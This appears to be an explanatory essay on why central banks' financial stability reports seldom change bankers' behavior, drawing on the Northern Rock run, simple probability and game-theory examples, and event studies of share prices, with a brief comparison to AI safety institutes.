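# Why official risk warnings fail to change behavior, and what AI safety institutes can learn from financial stability reports

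## How an official warning is meant to work

A financial stability report (FSR) is a central bank's regular public assessment of what could go wrong in the financial system. Most central banks that publish one do so twice a year. A typical issue covers the economy, the debts of households and companies, and the condition of banks, insurers and investment funds. It usually sets out the main dangers and often includes a stress test, which estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a severe hypothetical downturn. The European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the euro countries, calls its FSR a Review. The readers are bankers, investors, supervisors, journalists and politicians, and few of them have any duty to do what the central bank would like.

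The oldest of these reports date from the 1990s, so officials now have some thirty years of experience warning in public about a danger that seldom occurs. Governments have only recently begun to issue public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### Origins and spread

In Sweden and Norway the practice grew out of bank failures. Sweden deregulated its lenders in the 1980s, a banking crisis followed, and the economy shrank by a total of 4 percent between 1991 and 1993. Johansson, Molin and colleagues (2018), in *The Riksbank's work with financial stability*, recall that no Swedish authority had an explicit mandate to monitor the financial system, and that neither officials nor bankers saw the risks clearly enough. Two officials who had managed the crisis then became governor and deputy governor of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, which started a twice-yearly report in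 November 1997. Norway had a similar crisis, and its central bank, Norges Bank (2003), concluded that someone had to watch the wider economy for trends that could threaten the banks. Norges Bank says its report began in 1997, though Johansson and colleagues cite an issue from December 1996.

The Bank of England came first, in the autumn of 1996, and its motives are less clear. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2024), in *Communication for financial crisis prevention*, a retrospective by ECB staff, write that it was reacting to the crises of the early 1990s, as the two Nordic banks were. But in the first issue of the Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (1996), co-published with an investment regulator, the heads of the two bodies gave other reasons: much of their work had so far gone on "behind the scenes", the public now expected more of regulation, and people needed to understand its limits. The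 listed aims were all about promoting new thinking and debate, and did not include warning anyone. The opening article nevertheless warned that banks had plenty of capital and were competing for market share, and that at such times "rigorous credit assessment often takes second place". Rodgers (1996) reported the launch in *The Independent* under the headline *Bad debt looms, banks warned*.

Sweden's first issue was reassuring instead. In the announcement, *Satisfactory stability in the financial system*, the Riksbank said that stronger competition among banks posed no threat. Publishing was still controversial, because many people argued that a central bank could unsettle markets merely by disclosing its opinion of them. The Riksbank went ahead, partly because it lacked more concrete tools, and hoped to nudge banks into reducing their risks through "moral suasion", or influence through words.

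*Financial Stability Reports* (Čihák, Muñoz and colleagues, 2012) counts one central bank publishing such a report in 1996, about 50 in 2005 and about 80 in 2011. *What Can We Learn from Financial Stability Reports?* (Comelli and Ogawa, 2021) puts the figure for 2020 at close to 120 jurisdictions. Some central banks stopped publishing. France's withdrew its assessment from public view in 2007, and Ireland's, in one of the economies hit hardest by the global financial crisis, stopped publishing in 2008. The United States began only in 2011, through a council of regulators.

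Over the same period the stated purpose moved toward warning, at least in the countries that began the practice. The Bank of England renamed its Review a Report in July 2006 and promised a clearer and more forward-looking assessment of the key risks in the press notice for that issue, *Balancing risk and return in the UK financial system*. The stated aim of the Riksbank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) is "to draw attention to, and warn of, risks". Elsewhere the aims differ a good deal. Among the eight countries that Čihák and colleagues examined closely, Latvia's central bank set out to evaluate how the financial system was performing, while Iceland's wanted to help market participants manage their own risks, focus its contingency planning and explain how it carried out its legal task.

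### A bank that borrows short and lends long

A simple example shows what the reports are about. Suppose a bank holds £100 million of mortgages, which its customers will repay over 25 years. It has £5 million of capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses), £55 million of deposits and £40 million of three-month loans from other financial firms. The figures are invented, but Johansson and colleagues describe making long-term loans with short-term borrowing as the basic business of a bank. In most quarters these firms renew their loans and the bank has no trouble.

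The bank's dependence on renewal is a vulnerability, a weakness that can last for years. A trigger is an event that turns the vulnerability into losses, such as a rumor or a default at another bank. If the firms now refuse to renew, the bank has to find £40 million within three months, while its mortgage customers owe it only their monthly installments. If it sells mortgages quickly at 10 percent below their value, it has to sell about £44.4 million of them, and the £4.4 million loss wipes out nearly all of its capital even though no borrower has missed a payment.

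Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and harms the wider economy. The Riksbank's *Financial Market Report* (1997), the first of the Swedish series, explained it with a row of dominoes. Bank A fails to pay bank B, so B cannot pay bank C, and B and C both face failure although their only problem is A's missed payment. Trouble can also spread without a missed payment, when lenders who cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones withdraw their money from both.

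Macroprudential policy is a set of rules that protect the whole financial system, such as extra bank capital or limits on mortgage size. With £10 million of capital, the bank above would survive its forced sale and keep more than half of that capital. But such rules are slow to take effect. Fell and colleagues note that banks must get a year's notice before a change in the countercyclical capital buffer, a layer of capital that authorities can raise or lower with the credit cycle. A warning meant to lead to such a rule therefore has to come more than a year before the trigger, when there is only the vulnerability to point to.

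Many bodies that issue official warnings cannot make rules. In a late 2014 review, *External assessment of Norges Bank's work on financial stability*, Wettergren observed that Norges Bank had no compulsory tools for preventing instability and concluded that "communication is key".

AI safety institutes are in much the same position. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks, whatever its official name. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore had all set one up by mid-2024. These institutes focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an overview on the OECD's AI policy website, they test models' safety-relevant capabilities, how secure the systems are and how they might affect society, and they publish results and research for governments,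 companies and the public. Most cannot compel anyone and have relied on companies to grant access to models voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office does similar work but can request information from companies and impose sanctions.

### From warning to action

When the issuer cannot give orders, a warning changes behavior only if several conditions are met. It must reach the addressee, the person or body it asks to act, who must understand and believe it. It must also name an action that the addressee can take and that is worth the addressee's while. Jansen (2025), in *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability*, finds that the early steps are already difficult for interest-rate announcements, which have been studied more: much of the public never hears them, those who do often misunderstand them, and those who understand them may still not change their beliefs or behavior.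 A warning can fail at any step, and the cases in later sections fail at different ones.

The Riksbank's experience before 2008 shows how hard it can be to tell at what point a warning failed. Meyersson and Mikiver, who ran the bank's communications one after the other, write in *The Riksbank's communication before, during and after the financial crisis* (2018) that press conferences for the report drew at most a handful of journalists until 2008. A 2007 study of the six groups the bank most wanted to reach found that three of them, notably members of parliament, knew little about its work on financial stability. Swedish banks were meanwhile lending heavily in the Baltic countries. The Riksbank mentioned overheating there in the spring of 2004, sharpened its tone in 2006, and that year published a stress test in which a Baltic slump seriously weakened the Swedish banks, but these warnings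 had little effect.

Meyersson and Mikiver attribute this to warnings that were not clear or sharp enough. Johansson and colleagues add that the early wording played down the danger. An outside review, summarized by Čihák and colleagues, found that the Riksbank had voiced its Baltic worries while describing the Swedish system as stable. These explanations are all plausible, but they are judgments made after the event. None is based on measuring whether bankers missed the warnings, read but doubted them, or believed them and kept lending because their rivals did. Warning of a risk while calling the system stable is also not easy to avoid, because both statements can be true. For example, Norges Bank's *Financial Stability Report 1/2026* (2026) carries the summary line "Elevated geopolitical tensions, but the financial system is functioning well".

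Issuers have the most control over whether a warning names an action. From 2010 the Riksbank included recommendations for banks and others in its financial stability report, and reviewed what had happened to the previous ones. Wettergren advised Norges Bank to address its recommendations to the specific institutions it wanted to influence.

Making the action worthwhile is harder, because the costs and benefits fall on different people. Shareholders pay for extra capital every year, while much of the benefit goes to banks B and C and to the public. For this reason, the Riksbank argued in 1997, nobody could expect banks to allow fully for systemic risk on their own. The year before, the Bank of England had described the same pressure inside a lender, where credit officers who object look obstructive when times are good and expansion is the priority. A banker in that position may be entirely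 convinced by a warning and still not act on it.

### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Belief is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a crisis has a 5 percent chance of occurring in any given period, and that a warning appears before 80 percent of crises but also in 30 percent of calm periods. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real report. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 lead to a crisis, and 40 of those carry a warning. Of the 950 calm periods, 285 carry one as well. That makes 325 warnings, of which 40 precede a crisis:

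P(crisis given a warning) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

The warning justifies raising the estimated chance of a crisis from 5 percent to about 12 percent. A reader who expects no crisis after a warning will be right about seven times out of eight. If the report warned in all 1,000 periods, 50 of which had crises, the chance of a crisis after a warning would still be 5 percent.

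This issuer would gain more from reducing false alarms (warnings that are not followed by the harm they describe) than from catching more crises. If it caught every crisis but still warned in 30 percent of calm periods, the share of its warnings followed by a crisis would rise only to 15 percent. If it still missed one crisis in five but warned in only 10 percent of calm periods, that share would be 30 percent. The later section on the ECB's audience covers what actual readers think of false alarms and a constantly negative tone.

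Whether a 12 percent chance of a crisis is enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Suppose a precaution costs a bank £1 million and would prevent a £10 million loss in a crisis. It pays whenever the chance of a crisis is above 10 percent, so the warning gives the bank reason to act. But if half of that loss would fall on other people, the chance must be above 20 percent for the precaution to pay for the bank, and the same warning, believed to the same degree, doesn't change its decision.

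### The issuer's dilemma

A warning can cause the panic it describes. A depositor who thinks the bank in the example is sound has no reason to withdraw their money as long as the other depositors keep theirs in. Once a central bank has publicly named the bank, each depositor knows that all the others have read the same warning and that the bank cannot pay everyone at once. Withdrawing early then becomes sensible even for someone who thinks the central bank is mistaken. Johansson and colleagues point out that a run can start even if the original worry about a bank is not well founded.

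Meyersson and Mikiver write that if the Riksbank announced that a particular bank would not survive without support, the announcement could help cause that bank's failure. If the Riksbank denied any problem while preparing support for the whole system, people would stop trusting what it said. Their middle course is to say that banks in general are having trouble obtaining funds and that the central bank will supply what they need, though they concede that this is perhaps not completely transparent. The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, allows such discretion in Britain by letting the committee responsible for the report leave out anything whose publication it considers to be against the public interest.

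The danger of a run is greatest when the trouble is close and linked to a named institution, so there is a case for warning early and in general terms. But a vulnerability may last for years before something triggers a crisis, and until then the warning looks like a false alarm. If the issuer waits for firmer evidence, the warning may come too late for banks to raise capital or find longer-term funding. Fell and colleagues say both errors threaten a central bank's credibility. They see a similar problem with frequency, since warnings lose their urgency if they are constant and go out of date if they are rare. Once a crisis has begun, the central bank has to move from warning people to calming them. Meyersson and Mikiver say it must then stress what is stable and what it can do to help.

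### Why success is hard to see

Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2010) point out in *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* that failures of financial supervision attract a lot of media attention, while successes normally go unnoticed. Even a well-publicized warning can be hard to prove right, because people who heed it can prevent the event it warned about.

The earlier figures show how much this distorts the record. Suppose banks respond to the warnings and so prevent half of the 40 crises that would have followed a warning. There are then 30 crises instead of 50. Only 20 of the 325 warnings, or about 6 percent, now precede a crisis, half the share if everyone had ignored them. The 20 warnings that prevented a crisis look like false alarms, so a reader who judges the issuer by its record would trust it less than if banks had ignored it.

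Comparing countries only partly solves this problem. Čihák and colleagues graded reports for clarity, consistency and coverage, and compared the grades with measures of stability such as banking crises and bank ratings. They found little sign that publishing a report goes with greater stability, though better reports did tend to come from more stable countries. That could mean that good reports help, but it could equally mean that capable authorities both write and supervise well. The weak result for publishing is also hard to interpret, because countries with a past systemic banking crisis are more likely to publish, according to earlier research that Born and colleagues cite. Researchers have therefore tended to look for more immediate effects of warnings, in share prices, reader surveys and experiments.

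The reports also serve purposes other than changing behavior. Johansson and colleagues say that the Swedish report at first served mainly to steer the Riksbank's own analysis, since it forced the staff to work systematically. Reports also let elected politicians check on officials they do not direct day to day. In Britain, the Treasury must lay each report before Parliament. South Korea's central bank has had to submit its report to the National Assembly twice a year since 2012. In the United States, the chair of the council of regulators presents the annual report to Congress in person. Jansen would make accountability and trust the main aim of everything central banks tell the general public about financial stability, ahead of influencing what people do with their money. By that standard, a report can be useful even if no bank changes its lending, because a parliament can use it after a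 crisis to see what the central bank knew and when.

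## Warnings before the run on Northern Rock

On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers began queuing outside its branches the next day. In *The run on the Rock* (Fifth Report, 2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee called this the first bank run in the United Kingdom since Victorian times. According to the National Audit Office (2009), customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days.

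The Bank of England wrote about banks' growing reliance on market borrowing in both of its last two Financial Stability Reports before the run, in July 2006 and April 2007. It is perhaps only half true that the warnings were right and that bankers ignored them.

Three authorities shared responsibility for financial stability at the time. The Bank wrote the reports, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, and the Treasury had to authorize any rescue.

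### What the Bank wrote

In the July 2006 report, the Bank listed six vulnerabilities. The first was "unusually low premia for bearing risk". A risk premium is the extra return investors demand for holding a risky asset. If it rises sharply, the asset's price falls. The other five were imbalances between the major economies, company debt, household debt, the growing importance of the largest international banks, and dependence on payment and settlement systems.

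The list did not include reliance on wholesale funding (money that a bank borrows from financial firms and investors instead of taking it from depositors), but the Bank did discuss it later in the report. It calculated that the major UK banks had a "customer funding gap", the amount by which their loans to customers exceeded customers' deposits, of almost £500 billion at the end of 2005. It wrote that the cost and availability of the borrowing that filled this gap were "much more sensitive to market conditions".

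By the April 2007 report the gap had reached about £530 billion, or 23 percent of customer lending. Banks were filling more of it through securitization, bundling mortgages together and selling investors bonds to be repaid from the mortgage payments. The Bank wrote that if markets deteriorated, banks might be "unable to securitise existing assets". They would then have to fund new lending from other wholesale sources, which might be "difficult or costly to access during times of stress". The Bank also observed that firms had no recent experience of "a generalised drying up of liquidity across markets", which is much like what happened four months later.

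But the April overview opened with the sentence "The UK financial system remains highly resilient." The Bank mentioned wholesale funding in a paragraph on high profits and ample capital, and immediately added that banks' dependence on riskier short-term funding was "more modest". It concluded that these facts together gave "strong support" for the system's continuing resilience. The Bank also saw securitization as partly reassuring, because the bonds last as long as the mortgages behind them. Excluding securitized debt, the funding gap was only £210 billion and had been stable for two years. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the banks were handling the problem well.

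The Bank was even more reassuring about likelihood. In 2006 it wrote that "far and away the most likely outcome" in the near term was that none of the six vulnerabilities would cause trouble. In April 2007 it judged that several risks had risen slightly, and it called a sharp rise in risk premia "an increasingly likely stress scenario". It graded likelihood with words such as "remote" and "slight" and gave no probabilities, but it did quantify the potential damage. It estimated that each vulnerability alone would in most cases cost the major banks between 10 and 25 percent of their core capital, and that a severe global slowdown would cost them 30 to 40 percent, so the banks would survive either. Other central banks wrote in a similarly measured tone before 2008.

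The Bank also asked firms to run harsher stress tests that allowed for markets drying up, and it had already listed liquidity tests among its priorities in 2006. John Gieve, the deputy governor for financial stability, repeated the point in public when the April report came out. *British financial institutions taking on greater risk* (Langton, 2007) quotes him as saying that the growth of credit trading was making more firms "dependent on continuous market liquidity". The FSA's chiefs and Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, later told MPs that they had repeatedly warned banks in the first half of 2007 about lending too freely and relying too much on abundant liquidity, according to The Independent's *MPs accuse regulators of being 'deficient'* (2008).

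### A lender far from the average

Northern Rock was the UK's fifth largest mortgage lender but had only 72 branches. *The sub-prime crisis, the credit crunch, Northern Rock and beyond* (Hall, 2009) uses the bank's half-year accounts to describe its position at the end of June 2007. It had £113.5 billion of assets, including £87.9 billion of mortgages. Customer deposits came to £30.1 billion and shareholders' equity to £1.95 billion. Almost all the rest of its funding was borrowed from markets. A trade press report, *Northern Rock fallout continues* (2007), put this borrowing at about 72 percent of all funding. The bank grew by securitizing its mortgages and using the proceeds to make more loans.

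The Bank's funding gap covered the major banks as a group, and a footnote in the April report lists Northern Rock as a member. The same calculation for Northern Rock alone, counting only its mortgages, gives a gap of £57.8 billion, or about 66 percent of that lending. The group figure six months earlier was 23 percent. The Bank's statistic was accurate, but it did not show that Northern Rock was nearly three times as dependent on markets as the group. Anyone with the lender's accounts could do this calculation, but the Bank had good reason not to publish the result, since naming a weak bank can start a run.

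Some people did notice the risk. Hall describes investors shorting Northern Rock's shares so heavily that at one stage there were none left to borrow. After a profit warning at the end of June, the share price was half its February peak. Lionel Barber, then editor of the *Financial Times*, told the Treasury Committee (2009) that rumors about the lender's "excessive reliance on wholesale funding" had gone around for months and that nobody wrote about them.

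Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told MPs that the bank recognized in March 2007 that borrowing might become more expensive, and tried to slow its lending (*Northern Rock's Ridley Says Crisis Was Unpredictable*, 2007). If so, it was slowing the growth of its mortgage book while its existing funding still had to be renewed. If the board had acted on the April report the day it came out, April 26, it would have had fifteen weeks to replace tens of billions of pounds of borrowing before certain markets closed on August 9. If it had acted on the July 2006 report, it would have had a little over a year.

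Hall writes that banks hoarded cash in August, partly because they could not tell which counterparties held losses on American mortgages. Northern Rock looked for a buyer and kept the Bank and the FSA informed. One potential buyer wanted a loan of up to £30 billion from the Bank for up to two years, which the Bank refused. Northern Rock then asked the Bank for support. The authorities planned to announce the support on September 17, but leaks forced them to announce it on the 14th. The announcement was meant to reassure depositors, but it frightened them. The Treasury guaranteed the deposits on the 17th, and the government nationalized the company the following February.

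### The bank's defense

Northern Rock's directors told the Treasury Committee in October 2007 that nobody could have foreseen what happened, and the bank's chairman, Matt Ridley, called the events "wholly unexpected". According to The Independent's *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance* (2007), Applegarth said the business model had passed a test against a 40 percent fall in house prices but had not been tested against "the global markets freezing up overnight". John McFall, the committee's chairman, replied that they had been warned in April.

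McFall was right on one point in that exchange. The Bank had described banks losing the ability to securitize, mentioned liquidity drying up across markets, and asked for stress tests that allowed for it. Northern Rock's directors had not run such a test. But the April report gave them little reason to be alarmed about how likely or severe the event would be.

The Bank had described the danger of banks running out of cash, but its estimates, like Northern Rock's, measured losses on loans and investments. Northern Rock ran out of cash while it was, according to the FSA, still solvent, so no estimate of lost capital would have revealed the problem. The Bank had conceded in 2006 that its method captured credit risk better than liquidity risk. According to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* (2007), the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told MPs that the consequences of the credit crunch had been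 "nearly impossible" to predict and admitted that the FSA's stress tests had left something out.

In its October 2007 report, quoted in The Independent, the Bank of England wrote that it and others had highlighted most of the "individual ingredients" in advance, but that few people had predicted how they would combine or with what force. Gieve said that neither firms nor authorities had anticipated the "speed and ferocity" of the adjustment (Langton, 2007, *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says*). The Bank was assessing its own record, but the earlier reports support the claim.

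### Believing a warning and carrying on

Many people in the market apparently agreed with the Bank of England, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation. In July 2006 the Bank wrote that many firms may have believed risk was underpriced, but that there were "business risks associated with acting on that view when others are not". A firm that held back could lose profit and market share. In October 2007 the Bank said its market contacts had also thought risk was underpriced but "were afraid to stand against the tide".

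An invented example with two banks shows why this fear can be rational. Each bank earns £100 million a year while both keep growing on wholesale funding. If one pulls back alone, its profit falls to £70 million, and its rival earns £120 million by taking some of its customers. If both pull back, borrowers have nowhere else to go, so each bank still earns £90 million. The chance of a funding crisis in a given year is 10 percent if both keep growing, 7 percent if only one does and 4 percent if neither does. A crisis costs a bank that kept growing £300 million and a bank that pulled back £200 million, because markets close to careful banks too.

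If both keep growing, each can expect 100 − 0.10 × 300 = £70 million. A bank that pulls back alone can expect 70 − 0.07 × 200 = £56 million, and its rival can expect 120 − 0.07 × 300 = £99 million. If both pull back, each can expect 90 − 0.04 × 200 = £82 million.

| Expected profit, £ million | B keeps growing | B pulls back |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps growing** | A 70, B 70 | A 99, B 56 |
| **A pulls back** | A 56, B 99 | A 82, B 82 |

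Banks A and B each do better by growing, whatever the other does, so both grow and end up with £70 million each. If neither had grown, each would have had £82 million. Both know the exact odds of a crisis, so disbelief does not cause this result.

One can also ask how alarmed a bank would have to be before it acted alone. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis when both keep growing, and let the other two chances stay at 70 percent and 40 percent of *p*. Pulling back alone beats growing alongside the rival only if

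70 − 0.7*p* × 200 > 100 − 300*p*, so *p* > 18.75 percent.

Pulling back together beats growing together if

90 − 0.4*p* × 200 > 100 − 300*p*, so *p* > about 4.5 percent.

When *p* is between those two figures, both banks would be better off if both held back, but neither has a reason to hold back first. The example warning in the previous section, which raised the chance of a crisis from 5 to 12 percent, falls inside this range. A sharper warning might not help unless it pushed *p* close to 19 percent. A rule that made both banks hold back would raise each bank's expected profit at any *p* in the range, which is one reason warnings backed by the power to impose rules are a different case.

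In April 2007 the Bank had listed "possible co-ordination failures among market participants" among the problems that publicity could help with. In the example, publicity helps very little, because both banks already understand the problem but each lacks assurance about the other.

The evidence that real bankers reasoned this way is weaker than the argument itself, because it comes from what unnamed contacts told Bank of England staff. After a crash, bankers also have a motive to say they saw the risk but could not afford to act. But the Bank recorded the argument in 2006, before anyone needed an excuse, which makes it somewhat more credible. In spring 2008 the Bank added another explanation, that good conditions had "bred complacency" and that even sophisticated firms that thought risk was underpriced had trusted their own risk management systems. In the example, such a bank would expect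 a crisis to cost it much less than £300 million, so growing would look even more attractive.

Neither explanation fits Northern Rock especially well. Hall reports that its directors told MPs that the business model was a "good one" and that their stress testing had been "sufficient". They did not claim that competitors had left them no choice.

### Who was supposed to follow up

In *The run on the Rock* (January 2008), the Treasury Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for the company's difficulties, citing a "reckless business model" that relied too much on wholesale funding. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to make sure that Northern Rock did not threaten the wider system.

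The FSA was the authority with power over the lender, and by the Committee's account it had information beyond the Bank's published reports. It admitted that there had been clear warning signals before the markets froze. *FSA blasted over Northern Rock "failure"* (2008) summarizes the findings, which were that the FSA had stepped up its contact with Northern Rock but failed to secure remedial action from the board. After the run, McCarthy called the lender's business model "extreme", according to *Northern Rock chiefs face Treasury committee* (2007). MPA, a mortgage trade magazine, quotes King as telling MPs that the Bank had "no other policy instrument" than speeches when it was worried about market risks.

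The authorities also knew of a weakness in the rules. Britain's main liquidity requirement for the large banks made them hold enough safe assets to cover part of the sterling outflows they might face over five days. In April 2007 the Bank pointed out that the requirement did not count borrowing in other currencies, which several major banks were using more, so their safety margin might have shrunk. An international review of national standards was under way in response. Northern Rock was then shut out of funding markets for five weeks, from August 9 to September 14, far longer than the five days the requirement covered. In January 2008 the Committee was still calling the liquidity regime "flawed".

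The second part of the inquiry, in March 2008, dealt with the warnings. King blamed "hubris" in the banks for their failure to act. The MPs accepted that some firms had not heeded the warnings, but they also judged the system for issuing them deficient. They thought regulators needed to do more than make speeches and hope that someone would listen. According to *UK Report on Financial Stability Targets FSA and Credit Rating Agencies* (Hamilton, 2008), the MPs recommended that the Bank and the FSA send each institution a short covering letter with the two or three most important risks for its board to discuss, obtain confirmation that the board had considered them, and publish a commentary on the replies.

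A letter to a board would have had a definite addressee, unlike a report of more than sixty pages on the whole system, and a board that had to reply could not easily have left the matter to its risk department. It is doubtful that a letter would have helped Northern Rock. In April 2007 the Bank highlighted the low price of risk and company debt as the most notable developments, and covered reliance on wholesale funding in the body of the report. A letter limited to two or three risks might well have left it out. A letter also would not have changed the calculation in the two-bank example, although published replies might have given each bank some idea of what its rivals intended.

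The Committee also found that the arrangement between the three authorities lacked "a clear leadership structure", and proposed a new deputy governor of the Bank as head of financial stability. In its 2009 report *Banking Crisis*, it repeated its concerns from the Northern Rock inquiry and dismissed the government's changes to the three-way committee as "largely cosmetic".

Officials had also been slow to act on a warning of their own. In 2004 the three authorities ran an exercise that exposed gaps in their arrangements for handling a failing bank, and those gaps remained when Northern Rock failed. Another committee of MPs, which examined the Treasury's part, concluded that the authorities must deal swiftly with any shortcomings that emerge in future tests of this kind (UK Parliament, *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*, 2009).

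## Market reactions to financial stability reports

Most of the evidence on how bankers received the Bank of England's warnings in 2006 and 2007 is testimony from after the crash, when everyone involved had something to defend. Share prices are better evidence in one respect, because investors set them at the time, with money at stake. If a central bank publishes something alarming about banks, and investors learn from it and believe it, bank shares should normally fall. Economists have checked this for several hundred reports and found less movement than one might expect, especially after gloomy reports, though the reasons are harder to establish.

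### How an event study works

An event study compares prices just after an announcement with an estimate of what they would have been without it. This estimate is difficult to make because share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any central bank.

A researcher starts with a stretch of ordinary days and estimates how closely a bank's share follows the market. Suppose it normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a report comes out the market rises 1 percent, so the share should rise 1.2 percent, but it rises only 0.9 percent. The abnormal return, the part of the change that the movement of the whole market does not explain, is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 percent. The share went up, yet its owners did worse than they would have done on an ordinary day with the same market. The general formula is

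abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, β is the 1.2, and α is any steady drift in the share, here taken as zero.

A single abnormal return is weak evidence of a reaction, because abnormal returns average zero on ordinary days but vary widely. If their standard deviation for this share is 1 percent, an abnormal return of −0.3 percent is unremarkable. Researchers therefore add up abnormal returns over several days, average them across banks and reports, and test whether chance could easily produce the result. With 16 reports, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√16 = 0.25 percent, so an average reaction of about 0.5 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. The test could miss a real reaction half that size.

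The researcher also has to choose how many days to count. Counting more days captures slower reactions but also picks up more of the market's response to other news.

### Reports from 37 central banks

Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014), in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, collected more than 1,000 reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years and examined how share prices responded. Optimistic reports led to significant and potentially long-lasting positive abnormal returns, but pessimistic reports had no such effect. Speeches and interviews had less effect than reports in calm times but were influential during the 2007–2010 crisis.

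*Central bank communication on financial stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2011), the working paper that preceded the article, explains the method in detail. Its sample was 367 reports and 768 speeches and interviews by central bank governors. To score the tone, the economists ran the overview of each report through DICTION, a text-analysis program that counts words in optimistic categories and subtracts words in pessimistic ones. They labeled the top third of scores optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic. For speeches, they scored the newswire stories, since traders would have seen those first.

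This kind of scoring is consistent, but the program ignores context and could easily misjudge a sentence about losses that have fallen. *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (Correa, Garud et al., 2021) has since introduced a word list specifically for these reports. The labels are also relative. A report counts as "pessimistic" if it scored lower than two thirds of the others, regardless of what readers had expected from that central bank.

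For each country, the economists then estimated how financial shares normally moved, given the global financial index, the day of the week and recent trends in the local market. They based this estimate only on days at least 60 days from any report or speech. After each report, they followed the shares for up to 60 trading days, or about three months.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2010 draft, Born and colleagues put the average move over the following month at 2 percent in the direction of the report's tone. A year later they put it at a little over 1 percent. The detailed figures from the 2011 draft also raise a question about what counts as normal:

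| Average return relative to the benchmark (2011 draft) | After 25 trading days | After 60 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reports | +2.2% | +2.9% |
| Neutral reports | +0.7% | +2.7% |
| Pessimistic reports | −0.3% | +0.6% |

After 60 days, shares had done almost as well following neutral reports as following optimistic ones, which should not happen if tone were driving prices. Publication itself may reassure investors, or the benchmark may have set normal returns slightly too low, since an error of 0.04 percent a day adds up to 2.4 percent over 60 days. Shares did 1 percentage point worse after pessimistic reports than after neutral ones over 25 days, and 2 points worse over 60. These are simple differences between averages, not tested for significance, but they suggest that the contrast between optimistic and pessimistic reports depends partly on the benchmark.

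The contrast also depends on the period. In the 2011 draft, Born and colleagues split the sample at September 2007, the month of the run on Northern Rock. Before then, financial shares did worse than the benchmark over the 25 days after roughly six in ten pessimistic reports, more often than chance would readily explain. The average shortfall was 1.1 percent, but it varied too much to be statistically distinguishable from zero. During the crisis, reports had no systematic effect. Investors may therefore have responded a little to pessimistic reports before the crisis, and the crisis years may have hidden this in the overall average.

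Speeches show the opposite pattern, with their effect concentrated in the crisis. Governors mostly spoke about financial stability when markets were already falling, and share prices usually kept falling afterwards, but by less than the benchmark predicted. In the 2011 draft, returns over the 25 days after optimistic speeches during the crisis were 3.6 percent above the benchmark. These returns are hard to attribute to the words alone, because a governor who sounds reassuring in a crisis is often also lending to banks or cutting interest rates, and the event study cannot separate the effect of the speech from the effect of those actions.

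The 2011 draft also covers volatility, meaning how widely share prices swing from day to day. Volatility fell somewhat after reports, mainly in advanced economies, but not after speeches. It also fell after pessimistic reports, in about 60 percent of cases over 25 days. These results don't support the old objection, which the Riksbank faced in 1997, that a central bank could unsettle markets just by disclosing its opinion. But they are weak evidence that pessimistic reports calm markets, because central banks tend to publish such reports when markets are already turbulent, and turbulence usually fades by itself.

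### Why good news might count for more

If readers expect gloom, a gloomy report tells them little. The invented warning in the first section shows how large this effect can be. In that example, the chance of a crisis is about 12.3 percent after a warning and 1.5 percent when there is no warning (10 crises in 675 periods). Suppose that bank shares would lose half their value in a crisis, and that investors are 90 percent sure the next report will contain a warning. Before publication they already put the chance of a crisis at

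0.9 × 12.3 + 0.1 × 1.5 ≈ 11.2 percent.

When the warning appears, that chance rises by only 1.1 points, and bank shares should fall by about 0.5 percent, which would be very hard to see among ordinary daily movements. If the report contains no warning, the chance falls by 9.7 points and the shares should rise by nearly 5 percent. If investors had started from the 5 percent in the original example, the same warning would have taken about 3.7 percent off bank shares. All these figures assume that investors believe the central bank completely.

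In *Central bank communication on financial stability*, Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues scored the summaries of financial stability reports by the ECB and eight central banks in Central and Eastern Europe, and found that the summaries overwhelmingly emphasize vulnerabilities.

There is some evidence against this explanation, though. In their 2011 draft, Born and colleagues also scored tone in another way, designed partly to capture how surprising each text was. Shares still rose by 1.9 percent over 25 days after optimistic reports, and still did not fall after pessimistic ones. If expectations fully explained the pattern, surprisingly pessimistic reports should have pushed prices down. The measure of surprise may have been poor, since nobody can directly observe what investors expected from a report, whereas futures prices reveal traders' expectations about interest rates.

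### The Bank of England's reports after 2010

*Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) examined 73 banks and other financial firms listed in Britain and found that, on average, publication of the Bank of England's financial stability report brought no abnormal returns.

Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and colleagues describe the study's method on the Bank's staff blog. They first estimated how financial shares normally moved with the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized British companies. They then calculated abnormal returns for randomly chosen days on which the Bank published no report, to see how large such returns can be without one. Finally, they compared these placebo days with the days just after each of the 16 reports published between December 2010 and June 2018.

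For 15 of the 16 reports, the abnormal return fell within the middle 90 percent of returns on the placebo days. If the reports had no effect, an average of 1.6 would fall outside that range by chance, and the probability of seeing one or none would be about even. The exception was the report of July 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The vote had changed how bank shares moved relative to the rest of the market, so the economists drew no conclusion from that date. They were also cautious about a report from late 2011, which came out on the day several central banks announced emergency dollar lending.

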